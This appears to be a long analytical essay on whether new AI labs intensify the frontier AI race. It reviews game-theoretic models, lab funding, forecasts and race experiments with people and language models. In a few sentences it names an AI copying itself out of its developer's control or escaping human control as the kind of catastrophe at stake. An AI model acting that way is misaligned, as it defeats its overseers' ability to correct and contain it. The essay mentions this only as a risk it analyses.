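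With independent routes, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait. With identical routes, the best choice depends on the rival. If the rival waits, waiting is better (0.30 against 0.25), but if the rival deploys early, deploying early is better (0.20 against 0.15). There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both deploy early. Choi and colleagues call the second a race driven by fear of missing out.

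This race should be easier to prevent than the race to the bottom in the two-firm game, where each firm gained by going fast even if its rival was careful. Here each firm wants to wait as long as it trusts the other to wait, so a believable promise to wait could be enough to prevent the race, even without a fine for breaking it.

With these numbers, however, the race becomes impossible only if the routes are very different. The gain from going first exceeds the 0.1 loss once the correlation passes one sixth. Nobody has measured the correlation between real labs' systems, but it seems very unlikely to be below one sixth for two companies training transformers on similar text.

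A larger first-mover advantage also weakens the protection. If the early firm kept 80% of the market instead of 75%, the gain would be 0.108 even with independent routes, and fear of missing out could start a race. Different routes would still help, because both firms waiting remains an equilibrium at any market share if their routes are independent. If their routes are identical, each firm deploys early whatever its rival does once the early firm keeps more than about 83%.

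### When one failure harms everyone

The same numbers also provide a strong argument against diversity. The table shows the probability of each combination of safe and unsafe systems before any testing.

| | Independent routes | Identical routes |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems safe | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| One safe, one unsafe | 0.48 | 0 |
| Both systems unsafe | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| **At least one safe** | **0.84** | **0.60** |
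| **At least one unsafe** | **0.64** | **0.40** |

Diversity raises the chance of at least one safe system, but also the chance of at least one unsafe system. The average number of unsafe systems is 0.8 in both columns, but failures are less likely to happen together when the routes are independent.

Whether diversity reduces the danger depends on how the harm arises. If customers can move to a safe system when another fails, the main danger is that both fail, and diversity cuts that chance from 40% to 16%. If each failure does separate damage of the same size, diversity doesn't change the average damage. If any single failure could harm everyone, for example because one system escaping human control is enough to cause a catastrophe, diversity raises the chance of such a failure from 40% to 64%.

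A third lab on another independent route would raise the chance of at least one safe system to about 94%, and the chance of at least one unsafe system to 78%. A third lab that exactly copied the other two would change neither probability, but it would still add to the competition.

These figures describe systems as the firms build them. In Choi and colleagues' example, two firms that wait will find every flaw and release nothing unsafe. Different routes therefore lower the chance of an accident from 40% to zero if they stop a race that would otherwise happen, but raise it from 40% to 64% if the firms deploy early anyway. If firms on identical routes would certainly race, different routes reduce the overall danger only if they prevent the race more than three times in eight.

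Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one accident, and that the harm then stops. These assumptions fit a faulty medical chatbot much better than an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's control. Their argument for diversity is therefore more convincing for recoverable accidents than for the disasters that most worry critics of the race.

### Learning from a rival's accident

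A lab can take a rival's accident as a warning about its own system only if the two systems are alike. When λ is 0.4, a firm initially believes its own system has a 40% chance of being unsafe. If its rival's system then causes an accident, that estimate rises to 100% if their routes are identical and to 70% if the correlation is 0.5. If the routes are independent, it stays at 40%, because the rival's failure is no evidence about the firm's own method.

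Warnings of this kind give firms a reason to wait. When tests are imperfect and the routes are identical, a firm can best learn whether its system is safe by letting its rival deploy first and watching what happens. Choi and colleagues call this free-riding on the rival's experiment.

For example, suppose λ is 0.45, tests catch only three quarters of unsafe systems and the other numbers stay the same. If the routes are identical and only one firm deploys early, that firm expects a payoff of 0.06 and the firm that waits expects 0.14. If both wait, each expects 0.08, and if both deploy early, each expects 0.10. Each firm does better by waiting whatever its rival does, so neither deploys early, even though both would earn more if both did.

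Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" because it falls short of what would maximize the firms' joint profits, but people outside the industry may benefit from the delay. When an accident would do great harm to society and both periods matter equally, Choi and colleagues find that society is best off if neither firm deploys early.

Firms on independent routes don't have the same reason to watch each other. In the same example, if the rival deploys early, a firm on an independent route expects a payoff of 0.22 from also deploying early and 0.19 from waiting. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both firms wait and one where both deploy early. If both deploy early, there is a 70% chance that at least one unsafe system reaches the public, compared with about 20% if firms on identical routes wait and test.

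Diversity therefore calms the race in one example and removes a restraint on it in the other. The quality of testing accounts for much of the difference, and real tests are far from perfect. When Anthropic (2026) explained a revision of its safety policy in February 2026, it said that the science of evaluating models could not yet give conclusive answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time slower studies were finished, more powerful models were available.

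### Careful newcomers and a race to the top

A careful lab might also make the field safer by influencing how other companies behave. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. In September 2023, when it was still a fairly new competitor, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stricter protections if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. It hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape future laws.

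Anthropic considers this part of its plan a success, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies with such frameworks. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by delaying a model, so the number of frameworks is a poor measure of how much more safety work companies do.

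Setting an example could work if careless companies lost business. Suppose cautious customers in the two-firm game preferred the careful firm, and this cut the first-mover advantage from 3 points to 1. With 2 points of expected damage, a firm would then lose a point by going fast instead of gaining one.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, expects many customers to prefer safer models. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026), he suggests that business leaders may be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some versions of ChatGPT because Grok seems riskier, even if the two are equally capable. But customers can only choose the safer model if they know which one it is. They also have more reason to avoid a model that might embarrass them than one that slightly raises the chance of a worldwide disaster, since they would suffer from the disaster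 whichever model they bought.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from building AI depends on how developers train, test and inspect their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If many organisations can build powerful AI, how each of them builds it therefore matters a great deal.

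If one failure can harm everyone, even a careful newcomer adds some risk. Suppose two incumbents on independent routes each have a 40% chance of building an unsafe system, and a third lab enters with a 10% chance. The chance of at least one failure rises from 64% to about 68%. If the newcomer's example led each incumbent to cut its risk from 40% to 35%, the total would fall to 62%. A careful lab can make up for the danger it adds with a small influence on its rivals, as long as it doesn't also make them hurry.

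Anthropic's record suggests that this influence has limits. Its 2026 revision separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because the company thinks some of the strongest protections may be impossible without collective action. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly reads the company's stock-market filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does. Rivals may also follow Anthropic when it retreats, and GovAI fears that some companies will treat the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

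Companies sometimes match each other's openness. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. In December, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saying he was "responding in kind". The exchange shows that rivals can imitate good behaviour, but not that a newcomer has to start it, since OpenAI is the older company and published first.

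Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a different kind of careful entrant. In its founding statement, SSI describes safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together through scientific breakthroughs, and says that keeping safety ahead will let it "scale in peace". It also claims that its business model shields it from short-term commercial pressure. Anthropic has less protection from that pressure since it sold shares to the public in November. Amodei said at the stock-market debut that an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start, but critics in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) said the listing would test its commitment.

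SSI's isolation may help it be careful, but it also limits its influence on other labs. SSI isn't competing for careless rivals' customers, and its secrecy prevents those rivals from copying its practices. It could still help a great deal by discovering a safer method and sharing it, though its founding statement includes no promise to share one.

### Keeping power out of a few hands

Frazier worries mainly that a few companies will control AI. By his figures, OpenAI alone has about 60% of the market for consumer AI services. He compares these companies to Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph in the nineteenth century. A ten-word telegram cost 38 cents in the United States, while a twenty-word telegram cost 25 cents in England, where there was more competition. Frazier also thinks that large companies in a concentrated industry find it easier to win over the officials who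 regulate them.

He concedes that more labs at the frontier may make the worst outcomes more likely, including loss of control over a model and theft of its weights. He prefers that risk because he considers the harm from concentration certain and the harm from new technology only possible. But a certain harm can be much smaller than a possible one. A country can recover from high prices and poor service, as the United States did from Western Union.

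Concentration of power would be more dangerous if AI began to speed up its own development, because one company might then gain a lead that neither its competitors nor a government could check. A strong rival would offer some protection, but only if it were close behind, and a close rival would also leave the leader less time for testing. A new lab does less to spread power if an incumbent owns part of it, as Google does with Ineffable and Discovery Loop.

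## The case that most new labs change the race very little

A new lab must build something comparable to the leader's models before it can shorten the leader's lead or offer a safer alternative. Sceptics expect most of the new labs to fail, mainly because they lack money.

### What it costs to compete

The six new labs with known funding totals have raised a combined total of nearly $18 billion since they were founded. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in three months. Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 2026 also disclosed $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is about fifty times what the six labs have raised.

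The fifty-fold figure exaggerates the gap because it compares money the labs have already received with money Anthropic has promised to spend and must still largely earn or borrow. A fairer comparison is with the $146.6 billion Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, which is still about eight times the six labs' total.

The main obstacle for a new lab is sustained spending rather than the cost of a single training run. In late 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training a frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly $1 billion before long. Several of the new labs could pay that once, but they would also have to pay for the experiments that come before the run, then train a better model within months because the incumbents keep replacing theirs.

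Small labs may also pay more for the same chips. Anthropic told investors that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Reflection relies on a short lease of this kind, and about 30 months of rent would use up all the money it has raised.

Even very rich companies have struggled to catch up. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and Meta both released new models in July 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, neither seemed as capable overall as the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though both matched those companies' models from earlier in the year.

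### Forecasts for six labs

FutureSearch has tried to put dates on the sceptical view by forecasting when six of the new labs will first have a frontier model. It published the forecasts in August 2026 and has updated them since. AI does most of the forecasting. Agents built on language models search the web for evidence and consider how often similar things have happened before. A second step, described in *The shared world model behind every forecast*, compares each answer with the firm's forecasts on related questions and adjusts any that are inconsistent.

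FutureSearch counts a lab as frontier if one of its released models ranks in the top five on a recognised index. It mainly uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. A lab that releases nothing can qualify if credible reporting and independent experts establish that its model is as good as the leading ones.

In the table below, the median is the date by which FutureSearch gives the lab a 50% chance of success. The range leaves out the earliest 10% and latest 10% of possibilities. The last column shows the median forecast of each lab's compute at the end of 2028, in gigawatts.

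| Lab | Median date | Range | Compute, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 |
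| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 |

The two labs that have released general-purpose models are far behind the leaders. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 on the index when fifth place required 54, and Thinking Machines' Inkling scored about 25.

These ranges are so wide that the medians deserve little weight. The dates have also changed considerably. In its August reasoning, FutureSearch expected SSI to have a frontier model by early 2029, two years before the date in the table. Its separate page on the company, *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), gives June 2030. FutureSearch came first in a forecasting tournament in summer 2026, but success on questions that resolve quickly is weak evidence that its forecasts for dates as far off as 2039 are accurate.

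The six forecasts also rely on a similar judgment, so they are not independent. FutureSearch reports that the adjustment step moved at least part of every lab's estimate later, by a few months for SSI and several years for Discovery Loop. The reason each time was much the same, that challengers find it very hard to match the incumbents' resources. If FutureSearch overrates that difficulty, all six dates are too late.

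FutureSearch concludes that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the six labs has anything serious. It argues that anyone who invests in these labs must expect today's methods to stall. Its own dates only partly support that conclusion about timing, because it has predicted superhuman abilities around 2031, close to the medians for SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines. The conclusion is much stronger for the other three labs.

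The definition also sets a higher bar than a lab must meet to influence the race. When FutureSearch assessed SSI in August, versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held all five top places, so even Google would have failed the test. A lab in sixth place could still frighten the leader. AMI is building models of how the physical world changes, and FutureSearch acknowledges that an index of text models would not measure its success. "Never" is also ambiguous, because it includes cases in which another company buys the lab and continues its work.

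### Signs that the barrier is lower than it looks

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that newcomers can enter the AI market. The number of developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and firms usually stayed there for only a few months.

A model is on this frontier if no other model offers at least the same quality for less money. The OECD measures quality as a weighted average of test scores, and price in dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text). According to the OECD's *AIKoD data*, the price is a weighted average of 75% input (the text a customer sends) and 25% output (the text the model produces), adjusted for hidden reasoning that customers also pay for. Without that adjustment, a model that costs $2 for input and $10 for output has a price of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10, or $4.

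Suppose this model scores 60 for quality, a second scores 50 and costs $1, and a third scores 45 and costs $2. The first two are on the economic frontier, but the third is not, because the second is both better and cheaper. A developer can therefore reach this frontier with a model far less capable than the best, if it is cheap enough. The OECD's count shows that more companies can sell a model worth buying, but not that eight can build the most advanced AI.

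Cheap models can still affect the leaders' income. In *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) point out that many users don't need the best model and would rather pay a tenth of the price for one that is good enough. Anthropic's filing shows that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nolan suggests that cheaper competitors may be part of the reason. But Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in that period, so the pressure was modest.

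Chinese developers of open-weight models are a better counterexample, because some of them have come close to the leaders in ability as well as price. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days between a closed lab's public model first reaching the same score and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. The true gap may be larger, because closed labs can have better models that they haven't released.

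These companies did this even though US export controls limited their access to the best chips. DeepSeek also built R1 for a fraction of what other leading models cost to develop, according to André and colleagues. Moonshot took roughly three years to reach third place on the Artificial Analysis index, and Musk's xAI took about 28 months to reach the frontier, FutureSearch notes. At those speeds, SSI would reach the frontier between October 2026 and mid-2027, about four years before its median date in the table. However, Moonshot and xAI both succeeded, and a fair average would also include the labs that never reached the frontier.

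Sceptics can answer that catching up costs less than leading, because a follower already knows which methods work. The Chinese successes also make it harder for a new lab to affect the race, because an entrant must now beat open-weight models that are about three months behind the leader to shorten its lead. Neither Reflection nor Thinking Machines is close to doing so. In October, an open-weight model from Xiaomi scored 46 on the index, far above Beam and Inkling.

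The cost argument would fail if a new lab could train a model with a fiftieth of the usual compute, since $18 billion would then buy as much progress as Anthropic expects from its $895 billion. The advantage might not last, because an incumbent that learned the method could apply it with far more chips. The lab would have to keep the method secret long enough to build a lead, or find one that gains little from extra chips. SSI's secrecy makes more sense if the company is protecting such a method than if it hopes to set an example.

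### Influence from outside the frontier

A lab that never reaches the frontier can still affect the companies that do, most directly by taking their staff. Four of Google's best-known researchers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop. Dean and Ghemawat had built much of the infrastructure Google uses to train its AI, and Vinyals had helped lead work on its Gemini models. Their departure probably slowed Google a little, though nobody has measured by how much.

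The same four people could also speed up the whole field. Discovery Loop wants to automate experiments, starting with machine learning research. If it succeeds and sells the result to the leading developers, it could bring forward recursive self-improvement without training a frontier model. FutureSearch's *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Should Automate Chip Design First* calls such work extremely dangerous and reports that the company's first job openings included none in safety or policy. Its median forecast for when the company will have a formal safety framework is August 2029, almost two years after its median forecast for the first research done by the company's automated system.

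New labs can also publish ideas that incumbents copy, which could make the field safer or speed it up, depending on the idea. Well-documented cases of this are hard to find among the labs founded since 2024, and several have published little. SSI has released no papers, and Ineffable had released none as of FutureSearch's latest count. A lab that believes it has found a better method has a strong commercial reason to keep it secret, so the most important ideas may be the slowest to spread.

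An incumbent can get a new lab's unpublished ideas by hiring its researchers or buying the lab. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025. SSI refused, and Daniel Gross, one of its three founders, left to join Meta's superintelligence lab that June. Axios expects large companies to recover former employees' ideas by buying promising start-ups that run short of resources. Such a purchase removes a competitor from the race and strengthens an incumbent. If the start-up's method is safer, the purchase also gives that method to a company with enough chips to use it.

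Reflection could be bought by Nvidia, which sells chips to the leading labs but is not one of them. A deal could therefore produce a stronger challenger instead of returning researchers to an incumbent. In *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, Constantin (2026) reports that Nvidia was in early talks in October 2026 to acquire the company or increase its $800 million stake. One option was for Nvidia to take on Reflection's staff and technology without formally buying the company, which could avoid a long review by regulators.

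Finally, a new lab can change what investors are willing to pay for. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* treats SSI, which raised $1 billion within four months of its announcement, as the turning point. Radical has an interest in this story because it is a lead investor in Discovery Loop's first funding round, but prices have changed. In August, FutureSearch expected investors to value Discovery Loop at $5.5 billion in its first round not led by Google. After a September report that the company was seeking about $50 billion, FutureSearch raised its forecast to $28 billion.

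Investors may also grow more doubtful of the incumbents. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear that spread in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 proved capable of much of the coding work that had made Anthropic rich. The fear was that if cheap models stayed good enough, customers might stop paying extra for the best ones, and the leading labs' profit margins would collapse. Anthropic still went public that November.

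## How an added competitor changes speed and safety in models and experiments

A new lab that does find enough money could push its rivals to race harder or reduce what they stand to gain from racing. Two economic models from 2026 cover these effects in more detail than *Racing to the Precipice*. Researchers have also run experiments in which people and language models take part in a simplified AI race.

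### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe ("doom") but makes the firm reach AGI later.

If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole shifts towards speed. AGI arrives sooner, and when it arrives it is more likely to end in doom.

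A simple lottery, much cruder than their model, shows one reason for the shift. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and its own safety work matters only if it wins. If two firms spend 5 units each and one adds another unit, its chance rises from 50% to 54.5%. If four firms spend 2.5 units each and one adds a unit, its chance rises from 25% to 31.8%. With four firms, the extra unit raises the firm's chance by 6.8 percentage points instead of 4.5, and its safety work matters only a quarter of the time instead of half.

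In the short run, the pool of AI researchers and chips is roughly fixed, and new labs mostly redivide it. Over several years, the pool grows because new investment pays for more chips and for training more people.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI, after allowing for doom, turns from positive to negative for the firms. They race anyway "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work. Doom would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

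For example, suppose the winner gains 100 points if its AGI is safe, and every firm loses 50 points if there is doom, even if it has quit the race. If four equal firms race and the chance of doom is 50%, each expects to lose 12.5 points (0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 50 = −12.5). If one firm quits and the chance of doom falls only to 45%, that firm expects to lose 22.5 points (0.45 × 50). It therefore stays in the race, although all four would be better off if nobody built AGI.

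Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom also depends on the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can reduce the risk, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, because firms can do more safety work while also developing faster. Above it, extra resources must therefore increase the risk. More funding could thus offset some of the harm from an added competitor when there are few firms, but would make the harm worse when there are many. Nobody has worked out whether the real industry is above or below the critical number.

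### What a lab gains from one month's speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much faster labs go when another one joins the race. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has its own compute, which doubles every six months, and chooses what share to devote to research into more capable models. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

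In this model, going faster is dangerous even though labs never cut their safety research, because each more capable AI system arrives when researchers have learned less about controlling it. In Gan's example, an extra year of safety research reduces the danger of every later system by 64%.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. In the model, a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of every lab.

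A lab that slows down reduces this hazard but gives its rivals a head start. Gan therefore calculates a hurdle, which is how much a month's industry-wide delay must lower total hazard before a racing lab would accept a month's delay of its own. Labs go faster when the hurdle is higher. The hurdle depends on five quantities.

- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the discount rate, the cost of receiving a payoff one month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
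- *B* is what each lab is worth if there is no catastrophe, whoever leads the market.
- Π is the extra prize for leading the market, which Gan sets at 3*B*.
- κ is how much a head start helps. Gan uses 0.075, which makes a lab that is a year ahead of a rival 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win the prize.

With three equal labs, each has a one-third chance of winning. Arriving a month earlier raises that chance by κ × ⅓ × ⅔, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05*B*. The lab expects to be worth 2*B* in total (*B* plus a one-third chance of 3*B*), so the higher chance of winning adds 2.5%. Receiving everything a month sooner adds another 0.25%, for a total gain of 2.75%.

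Against this gain, the lab weighs the extra hazard. In the main version of the model, total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are, so each of three labs produces a third of it. A month's delay at one lab does only a third as much good as a month's delay at all three. The lab will accept it only if a month across the industry is worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The same steps for any number of labs give

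hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*).

The table shows what happens as labs join. The last column is the chance of a catastrophe during the whole period.

| Labs | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

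These percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The middle row is therefore an input to the model, and the other two rows are its results.

In this model, a single lab has no rivals and takes the full risk into account, so the chance of catastrophe is 6%. The first rival adds 47 percentage points, the second adds 22 and the third adds 6. A fifth lab adds nothing, because four labs already spend everything on capability research except the 5% reserved for safety. Most of the added risk therefore comes from the first two rivals.

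The value of a head start matters as much as the number of labs. With three labs, the chance of catastrophe is 49% if κ is halved, which is lower than the table's figure for two labs, and 81% if κ is doubled, the same as for four labs.

Gan assumes κ stays the same however many labs there are, which would be wrong if customers in a crowded market switched more easily between companies' models. If a fourth lab's arrival halved κ, the hurdle would be 5.8% under the formula, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to roughly 59%. An extra competitor could therefore make the race safer, but only by making an early lead much less valuable. Gan fitted κ to a scenario rather than measuring it in any market, so the model can't show whether this is likely.

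### When each lab adds its own danger

The hurdle's rise when a fourth lab joins the first three depends on the questionable assumption that each lab then produces a quarter of the hazard instead of a third, and so counts less of the danger as its own. A company's models don't become less dangerous because another company has opened. The gain from speed doesn't explain the rise, since a lab's gain from a month's speed hardly changes when the fourth lab arrives, and the part that comes from the prize falls slightly, from 2.5% to 2.4%.

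Gan also solves a version in which each lab's hazard at a given speed stays fixed, at a third of the original total. This seems more realistic for labs of equal size. The hurdle becomes

3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)Π/(Π + *NB*).

The hurdles in the table below come from this formula. Gan doesn't list the other results for every number of labs, so those outside the three-lab row are interpolated between Gan's published figures.

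| Labs | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | about 34% | about 56% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 8.0% | about 44% | about 83% |
| 5 | 7.5% | about 34% | about 87% |

After the third lab, each additional lab makes the others slow down. A month's head start adds 1.7 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning when there are three labs, but only 1.2 points when there are five. Each lab then has less to gain from the prize relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe, which weakens its incentive to race.

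The total danger still rises, because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe. Gan finds this at every step from one lab to five, but the result comes from particular numbers and doesn't prove that the danger always rises.

Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, far below the 75% in the main version, and reruns the three-lab case with a 25% risk. The hurdle drops from 8.3% to 1.7%, because a month's delay now prevents much less harm. Gan reports this case only for three labs, but scaling down the main version's results gives a chance of catastrophe of roughly 15% for two labs, 25% for three and 30% for four. A third lab then adds about 10 percentage points instead of 22, and a fourth about 5 instead of 6.

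The fit no longer holds when the risk is below about 12%. Three labs would spend more than half their compute on capability research if they were impatient and counted only a third of the hazard, even without a prize for coming first.

In both versions, each added lab has as much compute as the existing ones, so the results probably overstate the effect of the much smaller labs founded since 2024. Safety research stays at 5%, so the model does not test whether a new rival makes companies cut their safety teams.

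### A race among teams that copy success

The labs in Gan's model calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that teams copy whichever strategy has been earning the most. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, predicts which strategies will spread through an industry even if nobody works out the best one.

In the game, teams complete a series of development rounds, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A safe team pays a cost each round. An unsafe team avoids the cost and moves 1.5 times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything. Some teams are always safe and some are always unsafe. A third group starts safe and becomes unsafe if a rival was unsafe in the previous round.

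In a short race, the prize matters much more than sales along the way. The teams share the prize in the same way whether all are safe or all are unsafe. If all are unsafe, they get it 1.5 times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of disaster. They are therefore better off all being safe if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 33%. This threshold is the same for any number of teams.

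Safe behaviour spreads only when the risk of disaster is much higher. To find that threshold, Han and colleagues add up what each strategy earns across every possible mix of safe and unsafe teams. With two teams, a safe team wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, a total of 0.5. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, a total of 1.5. Multiplying the unsafe team's total by its speed, 1.5, and its chance of avoiding disaster, 1 − *p*, gives 2.25 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 0.5 only if *p* is above 78%.

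With more teams, a safe team gets a share of the prize only if every rival is also safe. The threshold for *N* teams with speed *s* is

*p* > 1 − 1/[*sN*(1 + ½ + … + 1/*N*)].

When *s* is 1.5, the threshold is 88% for three teams, 92% for four and 94% for five. At any risk between 33% and the threshold, all teams would be better off if they all acted safely, but they end up acting unsafely. Adding competitors widens this range.

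Adding a third team changes behaviour only when the disaster risk is between 78% and 88%. At a lower risk, such as 60%, two teams already ignore safety. Similarly, the labs in Gan's model cannot go any faster once they reach 95%. Both models suggest that a new competitor does the most harm when developers are still holding back.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize. Han and colleagues assume the teams divide a fixed amount of income each round, so more competition lowers profits. In their main example, the market is worth 4 points a round and safety costs each team 1. After paying for safety, two safe teams keep 1 point each, three keep a third of a point each, and four keep nothing. Real developers with thin margins might likewise find safety work hard to afford.

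Yet a strategy of staying safe until a rival cuts corners can survive a long race with any number of teams. Under Han and colleagues' formula, if nobody inspects the teams, this strategy is more likely to win against one of always cutting corners whenever the disaster risk exceeds 25%, whether there are two teams or five. A team that cuts corners first benefits for only one round before its rivals cut corners too. This works only if teams can see what their rivals are doing, which is harder with a lab as secretive as Safe Superintelligence.

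Whether AI development resembles the short race or the long one depends on what developers believe. A company that expects AI to start improving itself soon is in something like the short race. If it expects years of ordinary competition for customers, it is in the long race, where an extra rival is less likely to make companies abandon restraint.

All of these teams compete on equal terms with each other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same game on networks, where each team races only against its neighbours. Little changed when every team had the same number of neighbours, but when a few teams had many and most had only a few, unsafe behaviour became much less common in both short and long races.

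A new lab that competes with the leaders in one market, such as AI for robots, might therefore do less harm than one that competes with every lab in every market. But Cimpeanu and colleagues vary only who competes with whom, not the number of developers or what they build.

### People and language models in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026) reports data from 341 people who played a two-company version of this game. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to develop safely, which moved their company forward 1 step, or unsafely, which moved it forward 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points each round, 2 or 2.4 compared with 0.6 or 1 for safe development.

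The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players couldn't plan for the end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner then risked losing everything. The probability was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. For example, with a 60% maximum, a winner who had been unsafe in two thirds of the rounds had a 40% chance of ending with nothing. The loser always kept its earnings from the rounds.

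Evolutionary theory predicts that players in this game will be unsafe 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 2% of the time when it is 90%. Domingos and Han compared these two conditions, as they had planned in advance, and found no clear difference. Their participants were much less sensitive to the danger than the theory assumes.

Their choices depended more on what had happened earlier in the race. People were more likely to develop unsafely if their opponent had just done so, if they were behind, or if they had started that way. These patterns need confirmation because they come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data.

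If developers behave in the same way, a larger field could be more dangerous because more developers would be behind the leader at any time, and one company's haste could spread to several others. Careful behaviour could also spread, as the idea of a race to the top assumes.

The experiment had no third player, so it doesn't test either possibility. In the game, a player could fall behind only by having been safe more often than the opponent, whereas most new labs are behind because they started later and have fewer chips. Such labs might not be able to catch up by cutting corners, so they might have less reason to cut them.

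In August 2026, a team that included Domingos and Han had language models play the same game and added races with three to five companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players. The table shows how often each group chose unsafe development in the first five rounds of the two-company race.

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
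| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

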